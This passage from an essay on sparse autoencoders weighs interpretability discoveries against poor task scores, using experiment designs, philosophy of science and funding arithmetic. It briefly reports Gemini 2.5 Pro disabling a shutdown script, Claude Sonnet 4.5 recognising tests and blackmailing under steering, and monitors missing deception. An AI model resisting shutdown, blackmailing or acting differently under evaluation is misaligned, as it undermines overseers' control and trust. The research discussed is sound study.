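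Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that researchers should measure consistency routinely and design SAEs to improve it. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents for TopK SAEs on language models. This doesn't contradict the 30% figure, which is a share above a threshold rather than an average and comes from different SAEs. Consistency is also not enough by itself, because two SAEs could learn identical latents that reflect the training text and that the model never uses.

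### Splitting and absorption

Sparsity training produces two further problems, which can mislead researchers even if every seed gives the same result. One is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, a small SAE might have a single latent for baseball, while a larger one might have separate latents for scores, players and stadiums. Neither dictionary is wrong, but the number of baseball concepts a researcher finds in the model depends on the size of the SAE.

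In feature absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The first latent may not activate on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation for "lion" is the sum of a "starts with L" direction and a perpendicular "lion" direction, each of length 1, and that the penalty is 0.1 per unit of latent strength. With one latent for each direction, both need a strength of 1, so the total penalty is 0.20. If the "lion" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone at a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 0.14. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the second solution has the lower training loss.

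Absorption is especially awkward for discovery because the label "starts with L" would look right on nearly every example that activates the latent. The errors are among the examples that don't activate it, which people are less likely to read. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers can't treat an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent.

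### Readability, scores and mechanisms

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four claims that people often conflate: that an SAE has recovered the true features, that a latent's label is accurate, that the model uses the described mechanism, and that the latent is useful for a task. Each needs its own evidence. The controls above weaken the first claim most, because a partly random dictionary or an untrained network can also produce readable labels, good reconstruction and respectable benchmark scores.

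These findings are less of a problem for accurate labels. A latent that fires on Supreme Court citations does so whether or not training with another seed would produce the same latent. The results on headlines and speeches, which Movva and colleagues checked on new texts, are therefore largely unaffected.

The basic-science defense depends most on claims about mechanisms, and no control so far has directly refuted one that researchers confirmed by intervention. An untrained network can't finish a couplet or answer "Austin", so it has no mechanism for either task to compare with a trained network's. Readable latents in an untrained network show that a label such as "Texas" is weak evidence, but they don't explain why Haiku answered "Sacramento" when researchers replaced its Texas latents with California ones.

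Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changes the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is +1 for French prompts and −1 for English ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0, but any other value would change the answer. A researcher copies the French value into an English prompt along the diagonal direction between the two entries. This adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1), so the second entry is no longer 0 and the answer changes. On ordinary prompts the French signal never reaches the output, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model uses this direction to represent French.

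Effects on the output are also easy to find. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimated how many of an SAE's latents make a real difference to a model's predictions. It counted 328 with the trained SAE, 225 after replacing the decoder with random directions, and 3,040 after replacing the encoder with a random one, because a random encoder activates nearly everything. An effect on the output is therefore weak evidence for an explanation of a latent unless it is the specific effect the explanation predicted. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) adds that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour need not be those with the largest effects when edited.

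The most secure discoveries are those that no longer depend on the dictionary, such as Haiku's character count, which a different seed could not overturn. Specific predictions about the swaps for "Texas" and "rabbit" came true, which would rarely happen by chance, but the swaps still used directions from one transcoder. The seed results are a good reason to train a second transcoder and check whether the same groups of latents appear, even if the individual latents do not.

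### A control for discovery studies

None of these results shows how much a trained dictionary contributes to a discovery. Skilled researchers chose the prompts, grouped the latents and designed the follow-up experiments. They might have found the same mechanisms with a partly random dictionary, using its latents as hints and discarding the bad ones. None of the discovery studies described in earlier sections repeated its search with such a dictionary.

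*SAE-Audit* (2026), which concerns predictions about clinical trials, comes closest. It compared an SAE with a random dictionary and with neurons, and tested the names given to their latents. On the task of predicting whether a trial would be completed, the SAE's names passed significantly more often than the random dictionary's. A probe on the SAE was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could be chance. This is encouraging for the defense, because the trained dictionary's advantage was in the meaning of its latents and hardly at all in the task score. But the names describe trials, and nobody in the study tried to discover how a model works.

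*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) reports more mixed results on a different task, removing unwanted information from document representations. Directions from a trained SAE worked much better than random directions, but carefully selected SAE directions were only slightly better than SAE directions picked at random. The SAE method also didn't consistently beat a standard statistical method that changed the representations to a similar extent.

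A direct test would repeat a discovery study with several dictionaries and analysts who don't know which one they have:

1. **Choose the questions.** The organisers pick behaviours of an open model that nobody has published an explanation for. Well-known cases such as rhyming won't do, because analysts would already know what to look for. Some of the models could have planted mechanisms, so that there is an answer key.
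2. **Build the dictionaries.** One group of analysts gets a fully trained transcoder, and others get versions with a frozen encoder or a frozen decoder. Another group gets trained transcoders from different seeds, and another gets only neurons, probes and patching. All the dictionaries have the same number of latents and go through the same labelling process.
3. **Hide the difference.** Partly random dictionaries reconstruct activations less well, so their attribution graphs would contain larger error terms and analysts could guess which kind they had. The organisers should therefore include a trained dictionary that is small enough, or has trained briefly enough, to have errors of the same size.
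4. **Fix the test in advance.** Each analyst has the same number of hours and submits an explanation with a prediction that someone can check without any dictionary. Other people, who also don't know which dictionary was used, run the checks and count every failure.

The third step matters because a careless random control could make the trained dictionary look better than it is. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), the random dictionary had nearly the same average number of active latents as the trained one, about 123 against 128. But its median was only 50, and 11% of its latents never fired in the sample used to set it up. The same paper also provides a model for the fourth step, a commitment made before running the comparison to describe its contribution differently if the random dictionary did about as well on at least 8 of 16 tests.

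The experiment wouldn't have to be enormous. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. If graphs from a partly random transcoder did so on 10%, about 100 prompts per dictionary would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The experiment would need more prompts if each analyst worked on many of them, since the results would not be independent. Korznikov and colleagues needed only about 12 hours on one chip to train each of their SAEs. Transcoders take more compute, but the main expense would probably be the analysts' time, and language models could do some of their work.

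If the trained dictionaries led to more confirmed explanations, that would be evidence that they helped, which the case studies alone can't provide. If the partly random ones did equally well, the mechanisms already confirmed by other means would still be real, but the analysts and their follow-up experiments would deserve the credit for finding them. The most worrying result would be if analysts with random dictionaries submitted just as many confident explanations and most of those explanations failed, because published case studies usually leave out the failures.

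## When understanding can outweigh task scores

Whether a discovery should outweigh a poor score depends on what someone is deciding. A scientist may be deciding whether to believe a claim about a model, an engineer whether to use a dictionary in a safety system, and a funder whether to pay for more dictionary research. A low probing score can be reason enough for the engineer to reject the dictionary, even if it matters little to the scientist.

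### Accepting a claim about a model

A low probing score gives some reason to doubt any claim that came from the same dictionary, since a dictionary that loses information can mislead the people using it. But a direct test of the claim counts for much more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the claims people derive from high-scoring dictionaries are true, against 20% for low-scoring ones. True claims pass a test 90% of the time. False claims pass 40% of the time if the test uses the dictionary's own latents, which may share its mistakes, but only 5% of the time if the test is independent. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a claim is true:

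| Probing score | Before any test | After passing a test with the dictionary's latents | After passing an independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 49% | 89% |
| Low | 20% | 36% | 82% |

The last figure is 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05). A claim from the worse dictionary that has passed an independent test is therefore much more credible than one from the better dictionary that has not.

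Biologists cannot check what a microscope shows by looking at a blood platelet with the naked eye, just as researchers cannot check latents against a list of true features. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen concluded that people do not really see through microscopes. Hacking defends biologists' trust in their instruments in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, and his arguments suggest what it would take to trust a dictionary.

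One argument is that a finding is more credible when different instruments agree on it. Small spots called dense bodies appear in platelets under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two work on different physical principles, so they are very unlikely to produce the same false image. Haiku's representation of character count has this kind of support, because the latents and the averages over text with known counts showed the same curve. Agreement between two SAEs trained from different seeds is weaker evidence, because both use the same method. It shows that the result is not an accident of one training run, but the method could still be at fault.

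Hacking also describes a grid that people draw at normal size, shrink photographically and view through the microscope. Because they made the grid, they know what the image should show. Artificial data and planted behaviours allow the same check on dictionaries, and the results are mostly poor. SAEs missed most of the artificial features in the more realistic test by Korznikov and colleagues, and helped little in the auditing benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues. Dictionaries have not been shown to deserve the general trust that biologists place in a good microscope, so each claim based on them needs its own check.

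In *Experience generalized*, the philosopher John Norton objects that Hacking used the wrong standard when he asked whether people see through a microscope, because human sight is prone to illusions. Norton argues that the right standard is whether a process connects the instrument's output to the thing under study. By that standard, a readable label counts for little. An SAE computes its feature strengths from real activations, but only an experiment on the model can connect them to what the model does.

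Experiments can still mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor that people already understand at every level. In a simulation of the chip, disabling certain transistors stopped only one video game, such as Donkey Kong, from running. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have concluded that those transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, when in fact they perform basic operations that aren't particular to any game.

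Breaking a part shows that something depends on it, but not what the part does. The swaps in Haiku are better evidence because they produced a specific new answer. The equivalent on the chip would be to replace a few transistors and turn Donkey Kong into a different game that the researcher had named beforehand.

### Relying on a dictionary in a safety system

A monitor's job is to catch harmful requests, so a low detection score counts directly against it. Suppose a company can review 1,000 requests a day, and 100 of each day's requests are harmful. If a probe puts 95 of those in the review queue and a dictionary puts in 80, choosing the dictionary lets through 15 more harmful requests every day. What researchers have learned from the dictionary about rhyme or addition doesn't change that. The dictionary might catch some of the five requests that the probe misses, but finding out requires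 testing the two together, which produces another task score.

In the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that any compressed account of a complex model leaves out the long tail of unusual cases, where risks often arise. DeepMind's probes on SAE reconstructions fit this argument, since their performance dropped most on unfamiliar prompts.

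Understanding is more useful for deciding whether to believe a score. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao compared shallow safety methods to fixing broken software by switching settings until it works. Someone who does this doesn't know when the problem will return. Gao, who also led OpenAI's study of large SAEs, thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know which changes would break it.

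Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example. It got a perfect score, but it was right to give more weight to the discovery that it recognised the tests. Suppressing that awareness required care, because the vector the researchers subtracted could have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, as Google DeepMind points out. Subtracting it would then have caused bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened, but considers it important to check.

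It is easier to use understanding to discredit a good score than to defend a dictionary against a bad one. One flaw in a test can be enough to make a good score worthless. To defend the dictionary, someone has to show that the test put it at a disadvantage it would not have in real use, and then get a good result on a fairer test.

### The case for open-ended research

A funder pays for future results, so past scores matter only as far as they help predict those results. Researchers disagree most on this point. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by DeepMind's team in December 2025, urges more of the field to choose projects by how much they would help make advanced AI safe. It asks researchers to explain how a project would help and, where possible, to expect the benefit within about ten years.

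Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. He also counted mechanistic interpretability as one of only two parts of AI safety research that seem robustly good to him. Rohin Shah, who works at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, incremental steps.

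The examples of Newton and Darwin give only limited support to open-ended research. We have no list of the equally curious people who found nothing, so these two successes don't show how often such work succeeds. Both men also produced theories that other people could test, so their examples support letting researchers choose their own questions but not exempting their answers from checks. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, adds that AI researchers face a time pressure that Newton did not, though he doesn't think this resolves Ngo's concern.

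Bau (2025, *In Defense of Curiosity*) prefers the example of Galileo, who pointed a telescope at the sky without a practical reason. Bau thinks AI gives people a second example of intelligence to study, one they can take apart, so questions such as what it means to think are worth pursuing even without a use. A reader objected that Galileo did have purposes, since he hoped to settle long-standing scientific debates. Bau agreed and revised the text.

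Another part of Bau's account is more awkward for defenders of SAEs. Galileo first demonstrated his telescope to the Venetian Senate by showing ships hours before anyone could see them unaided, and the senators could check the image by waiting for the ships to arrive. The telescope had therefore passed a practical test before anyone had to trust it about the moons of Jupiter. SAEs have mostly lost the equivalent tests on known concepts, although defenders can reply that they use other methods to check the hypotheses they draw from latents.

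Leo Gao's article instead argues for trying to understand neural networks fully. He expects this to benefit safety methods. He also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models and wants knowledge that will still apply to it. He argues that researchers can get feedback on this work. For example, they could replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the written explanations of its features, then see whether the model performs as well as before. Causal scrubbing similarly tests whether a proposed circuit is enough to explain a behaviour.

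Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, according to Gao, so researchers use weaker ones. He treats this as room for improvement, but it also means that dictionaries, which already lose to probes on detection, fail demanding tests of understanding too. Defenders can't dismiss those tests as measuring something other than understanding.

Much of Gao's optimism comes from a different approach, in which his team trains new models with very few connections. A circuit published in 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads, and he says similarly complex behaviours in the new models can be explained with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He also mentions Anthropic's circuit tracing as an approach that gives up some rigour to work on larger models. A funder could therefore accept his whole argument without funding another SAE.

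One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, because a person can't hold in mind all the detail that a model has learned about the world. The commenter saw little difference between Gao's approach and DeepMind's if the goal is only to answer particular questions better.

### The case for testing research on tasks

DeepMind's team bases its advice partly on its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately at a given sparsity. The team now thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could explain any activation in an interpretable way, because nobody knew what a lower but still non-zero reconstruction error meant. It learned far more once it asked what SAEs could do.

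In his talk on the change of direction, Nanda distinguishes two reasons for using tasks. Objective tests help researchers find out whether an insight is true, since researchers can easily fool themselves. A test that resembles a real safety problem also helps show whether the insight is useful. Researchers who only want to understand models still need objective tests, but those tests don't have to resemble safety problems.

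Understanding can be tested with predictions as well as benchmarks. DeepMind's team says that a proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction drawn from an explanation, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems after a warning that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. They predicted that the behaviour would stop if the prompt said clearly that shutdown took priority, and it did. They didn't need a dictionary or access to activations for this test.

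The team also wants researchers to state the final evidence in terms that don't come from interpretability. It considers "this latent matters causally, and its examples suggest that it represents awareness of evaluations" to be weak evidence, and would prefer a result such as "a vector made from prompts about evaluations increases blackmail". The requirement is useful because a researcher can meet the weaker standard using only the dictionary, whereas people can recognise blackmail in the model's output.

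The team concedes that undirected basic science may have heavier tails, meaning that a few breakthrough projects produce most of the value and nobody can identify them in advance. Its members disagree about how much priority such work should get, but agree that some of the field should do it. They still want the next researcher to be more pragmatic, because they think curiosity already draws more people to basic science than its results justify. They admit it is hard to tell how crowded the more ambitious work is.

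The DeepMind researchers suggest a compromise: explore freely in a promising area, aiming for about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms the findings. According to DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely, following interesting questions with whatever methods seem helpful and using tasks mainly as a final check. In one project that Lindsey supervised, the researchers spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" without a clear goal. They found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the assistant character, and only then asked whether strengthening it would make the model harder to manipulate.

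Lindsey also sees a danger in optimising for the final result. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. If the researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, they would have learned little about how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real. DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's looser method partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is plenty to find. A funder should be slower to give the same freedom to a team without that judgement or access.

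In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes argued that research can seek basic understanding and a practical benefit at the same time. His example was Louis Pasteur, whose work on practical problems such as spoilage and disease helped to found microbiology. Lindsey's study of awareness of testing fits this description, and so does DeepMind's advice to begin exploring where the answers are likely to matter. Stokes's argument means that funders don't have to choose between curiosity and use, but they can't use it to judge whether a dictionary is the right tool for either.

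### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh thinks that DeepMind's compromise will not last. He imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for whether a chosen metric improves, and expects researchers to end up relying on the metric because it is easier to read. Methods that look inside a model need more resources, yet they would have to beat less demanding methods that don't. Only research that beat those methods would then survive, even if other research had taught people more.

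This is a fair objection to judging every project by detection or steering scores. It applies less to predictions like the one about Gemini, since a wrong explanation would probably have failed that test. DeepMind says comparisons with other methods matter less when the contribution is an explanation. But the team thinks most safety-relevant contributions from current models are about methods, and it considers comparisons crucial for those. Much of the work on dictionaries would therefore still be judged by the scores that Yogesh worries about.

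A metric can also drift from its intended goal. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a carelessly designed benchmark but miss real deception. The team recommends checking regularly for such gaps, but Amer points out that it doesn't explain how to tell when a proxy has stopped working. He considers this the central open problem in the team's approach.

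Hendrycks and Hiscott would cut funding for a more basic reason. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule, and doubt that anyone can reduce terabytes of weights to an explanation short enough for a person to use. They also think the field's record is bad. In 2023, for instance, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, and the explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, an approach Hendrycks helped develop.

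Their argument is strong against the hope of a complete explanation but weaker against particular discoveries. A few paragraphs can explain how Haiku tracks the length of a line, but never all of Haiku. The better record of averaged directions in detection and steering supports their advice about where to start, but only for concepts researchers already know to look for.

### Judging dictionaries as a research programme

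The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a line of research over time. He argued that scientists rarely abandon a theory after one failure and usually adjust a secondary assumption instead. He called a line of research progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known results. One of his examples was Newton's theory, which allowed Edmond Halley to predict the return of a comet decades in advance.

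The theory behind SAEs has a mixed record by this standard. It suggested that sparse probes would generalise better than dense ones and that better reconstruction would improve results on other tasks, but both predictions mostly failed. A difference between the model's concepts and human ones could explain both failures, but this explanation is a degenerating move unless it also predicts something new. The distinction that Peng and colleagues draw between known and unknown concepts does lead to a new prediction, about how SAEs compare with other methods at discovering unknown concepts, but the results so far are mixed.

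A tool can be productive even when there is evidence against the theory that inspired it. For example, researchers have used latents to find curves, although the curves count against the idea that each latent is a separate feature. A funder therefore has to ask separately whether the theory is improving and whether the tool keeps leading to confirmed findings.

Lakatos thought it could be reasonable to stay with a degenerating programme, since it might recover, and he did not say when to give up. That may be good advice for a scientist who accepts the risk, but a funder who follows it could go on paying indefinitely, so funders need to set a deadline.

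### Conditions for a fair override

These arguments suggest six conditions for setting aside a poor task score:

| Condition | Decision | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision depends on something the score doesn't measure | All three | Evidence that the same weakness affects the finding, for example because the dictionary lost relevant information |
| The finding passed a test that didn't use the dictionary and that it could have failed | Accepting a claim, funding | The test fails when others repeat it, or wrong explanations pass just as often |
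| The dictionary made findings more likely or cheaper | Funding | Simpler methods find as much for the same money |
| The record includes the failed attempts | Funding | Unreported failures that lower the success rate |
| The findings matter to whoever is paying | Funding | Nobody would believe or do anything important differently |
| The funder has fixed a date and a result in advance | Funding | The date passes without the result |

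A scientist needs only the first two, because the truth of a claim doesn't depend on whether the dictionary was expensive or whether a probe could have led to the same idea. A funder needs all six, because a true discovery doesn't justify paying for a tool that added nothing to it.

An engineer choosing a detector needs to know how well it detects, and the task score usually measures that, so understanding shouldn't outweigh the score. If the test is flawed, the choice should rest on a better test.

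### A funding decision with invented numbers

Suppose a foundation has $1.2 million to explain puzzling behaviours of a new open model. One team proposes to use a dictionary, and another to use only probes, patching and prompts. On a probing benchmark, the dictionary team's method scored 0.80 and a linear probe scored 0.95.

Both teams have already run a pilot on an older model. Each tried to explain 40 behaviours, and other people tested every explanation without using a dictionary. Eight of the dictionary team's explanations passed, compared with four of the other team's.

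Before the pilot, the foundation expected each team to succeed on 10% of behaviours, and gave this guess as much weight as 20 attempts. It now estimates (2 + 8) ÷ (20 + 40), or about 17%, for the dictionary team and (2 + 4) ÷ (20 + 40), or 10%, for the other team. If the dictionary team had scored well on probing, the foundation would have expected 15% from it at the start and about 18% after the pilot. Direct evidence about discovery has therefore reduced the effect of the poor probing score from five percentage points to less than two.

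Each behaviour costs $15,000 in analysts' time. Training a dictionary for the new model would cost another $300,000, unless its developer releases one, as DeepMind did for its Gemma 3 models.

| Plan | Behaviours studied | Estimated success rate | Expected discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler methods | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| New dictionary | 60 | 17% | 10 |
| Free dictionary | 80 | 17% | 13 |

The dictionary team comes out ahead, but a difference of eight to four could easily be chance. If the team had tried 80 behaviours and left out 40 failures, its estimated rate would fall to 10%, and the expected yield of a new dictionary would fall from ten discoveries to six. The same would happen if half of its eight explanations had passed only tests that used the dictionary's own latents. Either problem would make the simpler methods the better choice.

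The foundation also has to decide what a discovery is worth. At $50,000 each, ten discoveries are worth $500,000, so it should fund neither team. But if one discovery in 200 is a breakthrough worth $20 million, the average value rises to about $150,000, and ten discoveries are worth about $1.5 million. This is the argument from heavy tails, and nobody knows the right numbers to use. The same assumption raises the value of the other team's eight discoveries to about $1.2 million. Heavy tails therefore support open-ended research in general, and they favour dictionaries only if dictionaries lead to more discoveries or more surprising ones.

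If a free dictionary is available, the foundation could begin with half the money, enough to study 40 behaviours, and pay the rest only if at least six explanations pass independent tests. A team with a true success rate of 17% would reach six about two thirds of the time, and a team with a rate of 10% about a fifth of the time. The rule would sometimes stop a good team, but it would usually limit the loss on a bad one to $600,000.
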